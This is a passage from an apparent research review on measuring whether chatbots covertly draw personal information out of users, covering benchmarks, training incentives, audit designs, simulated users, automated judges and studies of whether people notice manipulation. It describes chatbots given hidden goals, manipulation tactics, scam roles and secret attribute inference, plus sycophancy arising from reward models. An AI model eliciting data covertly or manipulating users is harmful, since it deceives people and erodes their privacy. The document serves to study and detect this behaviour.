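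An auditor should also record each company's retention policy, especially how long it keeps conversations, whether it trains models on them, who can read them, and whether deleting a chat removes it from the company's servers. The policy may allow more than the company actually does.

These terms seem to matter to users. The same survey asked people to judge hypothetical cases of a company sharing their ChatGPT data. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable, but whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference.

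### What dark-pattern benchmarks measure

Dark patterns are designs that steer people into doing things they did not intend, such as signing up for a subscription that is hard to cancel. The best-known benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), does not score unneeded personal questions, though it would be an obvious place to do so. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts in six other categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, posing as a person, harmful content, and altering the meaning of a user's text.

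The benchmark category closest to seeking personal information is user retention, which means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user. It appeared in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, but the average was only 49% when a different language model judged the replies. The prompts were also designed to provoke this behavior. In one, the user describes a terrible day and says they could really use a friend. Asking what had happened would be a personal question, but it would also be an ordinary, polite response. The benchmark used only one reply per prompt, so it could not show whether a model kept asking.

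Kran and colleagues derived their categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell subscriptions. A company that sells advertising has more reason to want facts about its users, so a benchmark based on its incentives might have included a category for personal questions.

Other benchmarks leave similar gaps. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) sorts manipulative text into seven kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm, but none of them covers privacy. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tests privacy, but it measures whether personalised assistants leak secrets they already hold. Shi and colleagues' list includes unprompted intimacy probing and excessive follow-up questions, but they used it to write scenarios for a study of users and did not score models with it.

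The largest recent effort, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), scored ten models on 809 metrics in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant tests, but the simulated users also tried to provoke failures, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The benchmark covers privacy and security, but describes a model as affecting them through the actions it recommends, which is different from the model asking questions itself. Outside experts can propose new metrics, so the benchmark would be a practical place to add one for unneeded personal questions.

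### How training could produce the behaviour

Companies often train chatbots on human ratings. People compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that score highly. Shi and colleagues describe how this can produce flattery, because reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that seem helpful. The same process could produce personal questions. If raters prefer replies that show interest in them, the chatbot learns to show interest, and asking users about themselves is one of the easiest ways to do that.

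Rewarding long conversations could have a similar effect even without ratings, because questions invite answers, which lengthen the conversation.

There is evidence that training can affect behaviour it was not aimed at. Shi and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that additional training that looks harmless can break a model's ability to distinguish which information belongs in which context. That paper tested whether models revealed information inappropriately, so it supports the general point about side effects but does not show that training makes models ask users for more information.

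*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues have become so normal in companion apps that designers may not recognise them as ethically questionable.

A company could test the explanation based on ratings directly. It would give each reply in a set of finished replies, such as recipes, three different endings: no question, an impersonal question ("Should I convert the quantities to grams?") and a personal one ("Who are you cooking for tonight?"). It would then compare the reward model's scores. If both questions raise the score equally, training rewards questions in general, and the personal ones are a by-product. If the personal question scores higher than the impersonal one, training rewards taking an interest in the user.

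The company could test the engagement explanation by randomly varying whether the chatbot ends its replies with a personal question and measuring how long people keep chatting. Longer conversations would support the explanation only if training rewards them. If the model also asks more unneeded personal questions after such training than before it, an unintended effect of training is a good explanation for those questions.

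### An audit of released products

KORA, a benchmark of the risks AI poses to children, has a version for apps that could serve as a template. It runs test conversations through each app's real interface, so the results reflect whatever the deployer has added to the model. It scores the company's practices separately, using 22 checks on things such as the privacy policy, sign-up process and settings, and compares a child's account with an adult's.

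The test would need more conversations than KORA, which uses four for each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. If a chatbot asked no unneeded personal questions in four independent conversations, the true rate at which it asks them could still be as high as 53%.

Each conversation should last long enough for a relationship to develop, and some users should decline to answer or change the subject. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) provide a useful method in *Beyond Small Talk*. They kept the intimacy of the user's current message constant and varied how much the user had disclosed earlier. The models' responses depended on that history, and most of the differences persisted for several turns after the user returned to shallow topics. For several behaviours, the models differed from human supporters most consistently when users pulled back, not when they opened up.

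Kwok and colleagues scored behaviours such as sycophancy and companionship, so they did not establish whether models ask more questions after a user opens up. An auditor could test this with the same design, which would be especially useful for companion apps, where almost any personal question fits the service. The auditor could count questions that go deeper than the user's last message or return to a subject the user has dropped, instead of counting unneeded questions.

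The following comparisons would help explain why a chatbot asks the questions it does. In each comparison, the auditor keeps the user's messages as similar as possible.

| What the auditor compares | What more personal questions in the second would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model alone and the finished app | The deployer's instructions or further training added them |
| Memory switched off and on | The product asks more when it can reuse the answers |
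| A paid plan and a free plan with adverts | Advertising affects what the chatbot asks |
| A reserved user and one who has already confided | The chatbot presses harder once a user opens up |
| The versions before and after retraining | Training changed the habit |

Suppose a model asks unneeded personal questions in 4% of conversations when the auditor uses it directly, and in 30% when the same conversations run through a homework app built on it. Most of the app's questions then result from something its developer did, but the auditor cannot tell whether the developer asked for them. A system prompt that lists details to collect could have produced them, but so could one that says "be friendly and curious". Companies usually keep these prompts private, and Kran and colleagues give this as a reason they could not systematically test finished products. To see the prompt, the auditor would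 need the company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand it.

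## Can simulated users and automated judges replace human participants?

Testing chatbots with people soon becomes expensive. After five pilot studies with 130 people in total, Zhan and colleagues paid each participant $4 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, a test with five conditions and 2,300 conversations in each would cost $46,000 in payments and take about 3,800 hours of participants' time. The tester would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model.

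Human trials also expose people to the harm under study. A participant who gives a data-collecting chatbot a real phone number has lost some privacy, even if the researchers handle the number carefully.

Testers therefore often use language models instead. A simulated user plays the person in the conversation, and an automated judge scores the transcript against a written rubric. Together they can show fairly well whether a chatbot tries to obtain personal information, but they provide much weaker evidence of whether people would disclose it or notice the attempt.

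### Consent to a trial with a hidden purpose

People who know that a chatbot wants their data will probably guard it, so researchers can't fully explain a trial of covert elicitation at the start. They usually follow an incomplete-disclosure protocol instead. Participants first receive a true but partial description, such as that they will talk to a chatbot and give feedback. Afterwards, the researchers explain the full purpose and why they withheld it, and participants can withdraw their data without penalty. Zhan and colleagues, whose ethics board approved this procedure, call it a "very mild form of deception".

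By the time participants can withdraw, they have already told the chatbot about private matters such as their debts or divorce. Withdrawals could also bias the results. If the people who disclosed most are the most likely to withdraw, the remaining data will understate how much personal information the chatbot obtained, so researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

The explanation given to participants at the end of a study only helps those who take it in. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz. The friends and relatives whom participants talk about receive none of this.

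### Real and assigned secrets

In the London trial and *Power of Words*, people talked about their own lives. This makes the results more realistic, because people have reasons to protect real information. But it also leaves the researchers with sensitive data that they often can't check or share.

The alternative is to assign secrets, as the Scharff researchers did when they gave participants a fictional plot to learn. Nobody is harmed if an assigned secret comes out, and the tester knows exactly which facts were available and which answers were false. But participants also lose nothing by revealing it. Someone playing a character with diabetes has no reason to feel embarrassed about it, and may mention it just because it was in the briefing.

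A tester can give participants a reason to guard protected facts by offering a bonus that shrinks with each one they reveal. However, losing 50 cents is not much like fearing that an employer will find out about an illness. Participants also learn from the bonus that someone may try to get the facts out of them, which would make them more watchful than ordinary users.

Facts the recruitment site already holds, such as age and country, are a reasonable compromise because the researchers can check them and collecting them again adds little risk. The false answers in the London trial suggest that people consider these facts worth protecting. But such facts are too basic to show what people would say about their health or money.

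*PrivacyBench* argues that invented secrets are an "ethical necessity" for tests that others are meant to repeat, because publishing real secrets would violate people's privacy. This is a good reason to use invented secrets in a public benchmark, but it doesn't make them better evidence of how people behave.

### How a simulated test works

A simulated test of covert elicitation has four parts:

1. **A profile.** The tester invents a person and lists their personal facts, marking which ones the task needs. A student who wants a revision timetable might have three exam dates, a part-time job, a phone number and a history of panic attacks. The timetable needs the dates and probably the working hours.
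2. **A simulated user.** A language model receives the profile, a goal and some guidance on how readily to share things. It doesn't see the chatbot's instructions.
3. **The chatbot under test.** It sees only its own system prompt and the conversation. The two models take turns until the user has finished or they reach a limit.
4. **A judge.** It reads the transcript alongside the profile and records each attempt to obtain information, the tactic, and any facts the user disclosed. It doesn't know which system prompt the chatbot had.

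The tester can run the same simulated student against the benign baseline and every other version of the chatbot, so differences between participants can't explain the result.

The profile also makes disclosures easy to check. If the student mentions a brother who isn't in the profile, the simulated user has made him up, and the tester should count that disclosure separately.

### Early simulations and scam dialogues

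*Beyond Memorization* (2023) describes an early simulation in which a chatbot made seemingly ordinary conversation while secretly trying to infer the user's personal attributes. After each reply, it refined its guesses and steered the conversation towards whatever would help narrow them down. The experiment suggested that models of the time could already do this. But the paper's definition of success also requires that the user not notice the hidden task, and a simulation can't establish whether real people would notice it.

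*MakeMeSay*, a game from OpenAI's evaluation suite, tests a similar skill. One model has 30 turns to get another model, which is playing a human, to say a codeword without making it suspicious. OpenAI used the game to evaluate its o1 models in 2024, according to TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*. The game involves a hidden aim and indirect steering, but the codeword isn't personal information, so a high score is evidence that a model can steer a conversation but not that it can get people to reveal things they would rather keep private.

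Scam simulations are closer to covert elicitation, since many scammers want account details or verification codes. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese, using every possible pairing of eight models as scammer and victim. The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim recognised the scam in about a third of dialogues or slightly more, and between 30% and 41% ended without a clear result. The rest, over a fifth in each language, broke down, mainly because of the models' safety restrictions.

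Yuan and colleagues warn against reading these figures as estimates of how often real scams succeed. Every victim had the same generic personality, and many conversations stopped only because they reached the ten-turn limit. The researchers also excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play a scammer from the first turn. Counting those refusals as failed scams would have lowered the success rate, even with the same victims.

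*A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) used more varied simulated victims, aged 65 to 85, who differed in how trusting they were and how much they knew about scams. The researchers also gave each victim a target outcome, such as complying or refusing, which guided the conversation without completely determining it. This helps produce varied examples for training a scam detector, but it makes the share of victims who complied meaningless as a measure of risk, because the researchers largely decided that share in advance.

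### Planted secrets in *PrivacyBench*

*PrivacyBench* tests the reverse situation, in which a model tries to get secrets out of an AI assistant with access to a user's messages and documents. Its method is still relevant because the researchers planted the secrets and recorded who was allowed to know each one.

The questioning model had up to ten rounds and either asked about the secret directly or approached it through related subjects, for example by chatting about 1980s music to find out about an 80s-themed surprise party. On average, five assistants leaked secrets in 16.31% of conversations with direct questions and 15.28% of those with indirect ones. Instructing the assistants to protect the user's secrets reduced these averages to 5.43% and 4.80%, although Kimi-K2 leaked more often under direct questioning with the instruction than without it.

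The small difference between direct and indirect questions, for example, might not apply to people. People in John and colleagues' survey admitted to more when the question was indirect, whereas the assistants seem to have leaked secrets whenever the conversation came close to the subject.

### How simulated users differ from people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with both simulated and real participants. The table gives the share of its replies on public policy that contained a manipulative cue.

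| Instructions to the model | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Covert goal, with manipulative cues to use | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

Rates were more than twice as high with simulated users. The researchers think this is probably because simulated users behave differently from real ones. However, they could also give the model harsher instructions when no real person would read its replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using simulated users.

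The simulation did rank the two covert conditions in the same order as the human trial, and the same three cues were the most common in both. It also included a benign baseline, which the human trial lacked. A tester could reasonably use such a simulation to compare versions of a chatbot, but not to estimate how often a chatbot would manipulate real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the assistant more favourably, so their ratings can't replace people's answers to a questionnaire about trust.

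These habits could distort a test of covert elicitation in both directions. A simulated student who mentions the panic attacks in the first message leaves the chatbot with less to elicit, which makes it look more restrained. One who never objects will answer questions that a real student would ignore, which makes the chatbot look more effective. It also prevents the tester from seeing whether the chatbot returns to a subject after a refusal. Testers could address this by instructing the simulated student to refuse at set points.

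Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the model playing the customer. Simulated customers matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English particularly poorly. A tester should therefore use several models as users and check that the chatbots rank in the same order with each.

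Training simulated users on real conversations can improve them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a model told to play a user and another with a model trained on what real users had written. They asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The first assistant did no better than the untrained original, winning 51% of comparisons, while the second won 58%. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help unless it had learned from real users.

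Simulated users can sometimes give similar results to human participants. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes research in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and document writing, where users have little reason to hide anything.

### Attempts, disclosure and noticing

A simulated user is most useful for testing whether a chatbot tries to obtain information, because the attempt appears in the chatbot's messages. If a chatbot asks a simulated student for a phone number that isn't needed to make a timetable, that counts as an attempt even though the student isn't real. The chatbot may make such attempts more or less often with real people, because they write different messages from simulated users.

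A tester can reduce this problem by using real conversations. WildBench, a benchmark that Suh and colleagues used, takes real conversations up to a certain point and has the assistant write the next reply. The tester could count how many of those replies ask for personal information the task doesn't need. This method requires no simulated user, but it can't show how the assistant would follow up on the user's answer. The tester would also need users' permission, because these conversations may contain personal information.

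Disclosure is harder to simulate because the student's phone number belongs to no one, so sharing it can't lead to unwanted calls. How readily the simulated user shares the number also depends partly on its instructions. If the tester describes the student as "private and cautious", the chatbot will probably obtain less information, and that result may reflect the description more than the chatbot.

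*PrivacySIM* (2026) checks simulated users against particular people. It gives a model a real person's background and privacy attitudes, and asks it to answer questions about sharing data as that person would. This is a sensible first check, but people's stated attitudes to privacy are a poor guide to what they disclose. A model could therefore predict someone's answers correctly and still be wrong about what they would tell a chatbot.

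There is even less reason to trust simulated users to show whether people would notice covert elicitation. In *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), five models watched the same 300 conversations about renting a home and decided at each stage whether to step in. The share of scams in which they stepped in ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the models. The models were protecting a user, not playing one, and none of their rates would be a sound estimate for people. But the range suggests that the rate of noticing measured with simulated users would depend heavily on the choice of model.

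### Checking an automated judge

An automated judge can miss real cases of covert elicitation or flag innocent ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. To measure both, people label a sample of messages without seeing the judge's decisions, and the tester compares their labels with those decisions.

An automated judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the sample. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. The researchers built the harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out the obviously innocent ones, so accuracy in ordinary use is probably higher than 57.3%. But skilful elicitation is more likely to resemble the hard cases than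 the clear ones.

The human labels may not be reliable either. When experts relabelled a few of the hard cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with the non-experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than the non-experts are, but 0.15 is very low. People may not agree on which borderline replies are manipulative. A narrower question, such as whether the task needed a detail, would probably produce more agreement.

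Automated judges are likely to have particular trouble with tactics that resemble kindness, such as the empathy that Cao and colleagues asked users about. For example, a chatbot might reply, "That sounds exhausting. Has it been like this since the divorce?" This expresses sympathy but also prompts the user to reveal more. A judge may miss it if it looks for pressure, or flag every kind reply if it looks for sympathy.

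To check whether a judge is reacting to tone, the tester can put the same warm question into two conversations, one where the answer would help with the task and one where it wouldn't. The judge should treat the two cases differently. The tester can also write an unneeded question in both a blunt and a friendly style and check that the judge flags both versions. Xu and colleagues varied the wording of their scams in a similar way and found that some models were more sensitive to wording than others.

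Labelling conversations with simple rules is no more reliable than using a language model as a judge. Lochstampfor and Roy first labelled their 3,201 scam conversations with rules, then found that 49.8% of the labels needed changing. For example, the rules counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. *PrivacyBench* used three models as judges and took the majority decision, which agreed with human checks 93% of the time. The judges came from different model families than the assistants, to reduce the risk of a model favouring responses from its own family.

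### When covert elicitation is rare

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading result if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 messages, of which 2% contain covert elicitation, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert elicitation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Innocent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

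The judge flags 6.7% of messages, more than three times the true rate. Only 180 of its 670 flags (27%) are correct. It wrongly flags just 5% of innocent messages, but these are so common that the false flags outnumber the real cases.

Scoring whole conversations makes this worse. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a conversation with ten innocent messages has a 40% chance of containing at least one false flag.

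A judge with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge checking AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one set of conversations, it reported no faults. As the paper points out, a near-zero rate from such a judge is poor evidence of the true rate.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work back to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula:

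*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.02, which is the correct 2%.

For rare behaviour, however, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the tester assumed a specificity of 94%, the formula would give a true rate of 0.8%, but at 96% it would give 3.1%. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, people would have to label roughly 1,800 innocent messages by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to include the uncertainty from this hand-labelled sample in the final margin of error. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

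The formula can give a negative rate if the judge flags fewer messages than it would usually flag by mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on a different task, replaced such results with zero. A corrected rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour never happens.

Comparing a chatbot with the benign baseline removes much of the problem. If the baseline never elicits information covertly, the judge will still flag about 5% of its messages. The 6.7% in the example is 1.7 percentage points higher, fairly close to the true difference of 2 points.

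As with tools that extract personal details, an automated judge can compare two chatbots fairly only if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose a blunt chatbot and a warm one both elicit information covertly in 20% of their messages, and the judge catches 90% of the blunt attempts but only half of the warm ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of each chatbot's other messages, it would flag 22% of the blunt chatbot's messages in total and 14% of the warm one's. The warm chatbot would look better only because the judge missed more of its attempts, so testers should measure the judge's error rates separately for each style of conversation.

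People can also check the judge's decisions. In the example, they would find 180 of the 200 real cases by reading the 670 flagged messages. The other 20 are much harder to find, because only about one in 470 of the messages the judge passed contains covert elicitation. A tester can estimate how many cases the judge misses by checking its decisions on conversations in which the chatbot was instructed to collect information, since attempts are much more common there. But instructed attempts may be easier to spot than unprompted ones, so the judge could miss more unprompted attempts than this estimate suggests.

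## How often do users notice that they are being drawn out?

Simulated users can't show how often people notice covert elicitation, so the evidence has to come from human participants, and there is little of it. Participants in the two trials of data-collecting chatbots weren't asked whether they thought the chatbot had a hidden aim. The larger studies that did look for suspicion tested chatbots that steered people's choices, such as which book to pick. A study of a chatbot built to draw out personal information had only 22 participants and no comparison group.

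### Four kinds of noticing

People can notice different things about a chatbot that is drawing them out. The table gives examples for the student who gave a phone number to the study-planning chatbot.

| What the user recognises | What the student might say |
|---|---|
| It asked a lot of questions | "It wanted to know all about me." |
| Some questions were irrelevant | "Why does a timetable need my phone number?" |
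| It had a hidden aim | "I think it was after something." |
| What the aim was | "It was collecting phone numbers for the company." |

A user can recognise one of these without the others. Someone who answers thirty questions from a chatbot that prepares notes for a doctor knows it asked a lot, but may put this down to thoroughness. In the London trial, people often felt that the blunter chatbots asked for too much and asked irrelevant questions, but they may have blamed poor design. The student was asked a single question, with a plausible reason, and would have had to doubt that reason to notice anything.

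A user can also suspect the wrong aim. If the student thought the chatbot wanted to sell a premium plan, they would be right that it had a hidden aim but might guard their money and still give out their phone number. Testers should therefore record suspicion separately from correct identification, and decide in advance how exact an answer must be to count as correct. "It wanted my data" is true of the student's chatbot, but many people would say the same about any free app. "It wanted my phone number, and the reminders were an excuse" is much better evidence that the student understood the purpose of the offer.

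How early users notice also matters, because those who become suspicious only after answering have already given the information away.

### How the method of asking affects the answer

Ratings of trust or satisfaction are an unreliable measure of whether users notice a hidden aim. A user may notice one and still be satisfied, or may suspect nothing and give a poor rating because the chatbot was slow. The ratings are easy to collect, though, and they don't suggest a hidden aim to users.

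Another method is to let people flag suspicious messages as they arrive, as *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) did in a study of manipulative chatbots. Flags show whether someone noticed before or after responding. However, a flag button could make people more suspicious than usual by suggesting that there is something to flag, while having to interrupt a task to press it could make them flag less. In that study, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, although on average they rated the presence of manipulation only slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale. A middling rating is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that people saw a little manipulation or that they didn't know whether there was any.

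An open question, such as "What did you think of the chatbot?", avoids planting a suspicion but usually leads to an underestimate of how many users had one. It misses people who don't think their suspicion is worth mentioning, and short answers are less likely to reveal it than long ones. Paid participants may also keep quiet because they worry that admitting to suspicion would spoil the researchers' data.

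A direct question, such as "Was the chatbot trying to get information out of you?", picks up suspicions that people would not have mentioned unprompted. But it can also create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. It implies that there was something to notice, so people search their memory for evidence, and almost any conversation contains some. Someone who thought nothing of being asked who they were cooking for may now find it odd. Others will say yes because they think the researchers expect it.

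Asking users whether they noticed is even worse after researchers have revealed the hidden aim. By then, users know the answer and may remember ambiguous moments as warning signs. They may also claim they noticed to avoid looking gullible. Questions at this stage are better for learning how users feel about what happened.

Asking people to recall what they disclosed doesn't measure whether they noticed being drawn out. In the Scharff experiments, people knew that they were being interviewed and still tended to underestimate how much they had revealed. The student, by contrast, would remember giving the phone number but suspect nothing.

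Each question can influence the answers to later ones, so the order matters. A tester can start with ratings, then ask an open question about the chatbot, then ask the direct question, and then ask what people think the aim was. The request to list disclosures should come next, because it suggests that personal information was the point of the study. The reveal comes last, and participants should not be able to go back and change earlier answers.

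### False alarms and signal detection

Measuring how many users notice covert elicitation requires a comparison group that uses a benign chatbot. Suppose 40% of people who used a data-collecting chatbot say that it seemed to have a hidden aim. If only 5% of the benign group say the same, many users noticed something. If 38% do, hardly anyone noticed anything, and the 40% mostly reflects the wording of the question or a general distrust of chatbots.

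Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint light, provides a way to combine the two percentages. A hit is a user of the data-collecting chatbot who says that it had a hidden aim. A false alarm is a user of the benign chatbot who says so. The measure of how well people distinguish the two chatbots is called d′ ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

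The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the area under the curve lies below the middle, and z(0.025) is about −1.96 because 2.5% of the area lies below that point. A d′ of 0 means people suspect both chatbots equally often. With 69% hits and 31% false alarms, d′ is about 1.

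Testers use d′ instead of subtracting the percentages because people differ in how readily they say yes. A leading question raises both hits and false alarms, and d′ is meant to stay the same when only this readiness changes. It stays exactly the same only if people's impressions of the two chatbots follow bell curves of equal width, which a tester can rarely check.

A benign chatbot also asks fewer personal questions, so a high d′ might only mean that people noticed the questions. To find out whether they noticed the concealment, the tester needs another group whose chatbot asks the same questions openly and gives true reasons for them. If people suspect this chatbot as often as the covert one, they are reacting to the questions themselves.

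### Unprompted remarks about influence

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, looked for signs that participants noticed when an AI steered their choices. They asked 233 adults, about half Chinese speakers and half English speakers, to imagine facing a decision in a financial scenario, such as buying a fitness tracker, or an emotional one, such as dealing with a conflict with a close friend. For each scenario, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

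GPT-4o powered three versions of the assistant. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. One manipulative version had the hidden goal of moving people towards a particular harmful option, and the other had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics. Both manipulative versions worked. In the emotional scenarios, for instance, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either, compared with 12.8% with the neutral assistant.

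The researchers counted the participants who mentioned signs of influence when answering an open question about their overall impressions. They never asked participants whether the assistant had a hidden motive.

| Assistant | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% (0 of 40) | 2.5% (1 of 39) |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% (5 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 28.9% (11 of 38) | 9.7% (4 of 41) |

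The differences between the assistants were significant in the financial scenarios but not in the emotional ones (p = 0.41). The groups were too small to conclude from this that nobody noticed in the emotional scenarios. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 9.7% versus 2.5% would require about 170 people per group.

People may have noticed more in the financial scenarios because they could check the advice against the buyer's stated budget and needs, so recommending an overpriced product was visibly wrong. There is no such standard for how to handle a quarrel. Covert elicitation probably resembles the emotional scenarios in this respect, since a user can rarely check why a chatbot is asking a question.

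Users can find an assistant helpful and still notice signs that it is influencing them. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were "largely unaware" of the manipulation, but this doesn't follow from their evidence that most found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 30 of the 38 people whose assistant had manipulative tactics called it helpful and 11 mentioned signs of influence, so at least three must have done both.

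For the emotional scenarios, comparing the assistant that had tactics with the neutral one gives:

*d′ = z(0.097) − z(0.025) = −1.30 − (−1.96) ≈ 0.66*

This figure illustrates the method but is not a usable estimate of how perceptive people are. It counts only people who volunteered a remark, four in one group and one in the other, so anyone who noticed but wrote about something else counts as a miss. One more remark about the neutral assistant would have halved d′ to about 0.33. In the financial scenarios, d′ can't be calculated from the raw figures because nobody remarked on the neutral assistant and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each group's size in such cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 for the assistant with only a hidden goal and 1.7 for the one that also had tactics.

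Each participant judged only one assistant, so d′ describes the difference between groups. The same d′ could mean that everyone is slightly perceptive, or that a few people are very perceptive and the rest notice nothing.

The calculation shows that the share of users who "noticed" depends heavily on how the question is asked. Suppose a direct question had led 30% of the neutral assistant's users to say that they sensed a hidden motive. If users were as perceptive as before, with a d′ of 0.66, about 55% of the manipulative assistant's users would have said so. One researcher could therefore report that fewer than 10% of users noticed and another that most did, even if both groups were equally perceptive.

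Several other features of the trial could have affected the remarks. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their vulnerability to social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which may have made them more watchful. But they were considering someone else's purchase or quarrel and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less watchful. The researchers coded the answers themselves, and if they knew which assistant each person had used, they could have read more into vague remarks about the manipulative assistants.

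### A direct question about sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, another study of steered choices, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked a much larger sample directly whether they had noticed anything. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

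Before the researchers explained the study, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | about 10% | 37.6% |
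| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The two approximate figures are Salvi and colleagues' overall detection scores divided by the accuracy of the people who reported bias.

Fewer than one in four people noticed the persuasion, even though 61.2% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, fewer people noticed, but fewer also chose a sponsored book (40.7%).

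When asked directly, about 12% of the search page's users reported bias, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. The books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing, so most of these users had probably not spotted the sponsored books. They may have distrusted online shops in general, or the question may have made them suspicious. By contrast, people who reported bias after talking to a persuasive chatbot usually named sponsored books, so most of them had probably noticed something real. A study of covert elicitation could use the same check by asking suspicious users which details they think the chatbot was after.

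The search page and the chatbot that showed sponsored books first both gave those books better positions, so some of their users' suspicions were correct and neither is a benign comparison. As a rough guide, with that chatbot as the baseline, d′ is about 0.54 for persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. The second value is less reliable because its two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart. All participants had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception, so they may have been more alert than ordinary shoppers.

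Another group in the study used a persuasive chatbot but was warned that it would promote certain books, which were labelled "Sponsored". This group's overall detection score, which counts people who report no bias as zero, was only 35.1%, so many people either reported no bias or named the wrong books, even though the labels identified the right ones. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people did not connect the labels with bias in the chatbot. If so, answering the question required judgement as well as observation, since someone can know that a shop is promoting a book without considering its assistant biased. A question about elicitation should avoid this by asking whether the chatbot tried to find out things it didn't need, not whether it was manipulative.

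These percentages can't be applied to covert elicitation, because disclosing something differs from being steered. Someone who types in a phone number knows they have given it, but a shopper never sees how the chatbot would have described a book without a sponsor. Users may therefore be more likely to notice that a chatbot is seeking information about them than that it is selling something. But personal questions are a normal part of conversation, and almost any of them can have a friendly explanation, so users might be less likely to suspect a hidden aim.

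### A month with a chatbot that had undisclosed goals

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) designed a chatbot called "Day" to draw out personal information. Over about a month, 22 adults talked to it, exchanging an average of 168 messages. Before each session, one model read the user's whole history, updated a psychological profile and set goals, such as understanding where the user's guilt came from. A second model then held the conversation. Depending on the date, it either explored a subject in depth or moved quickly from one to another.

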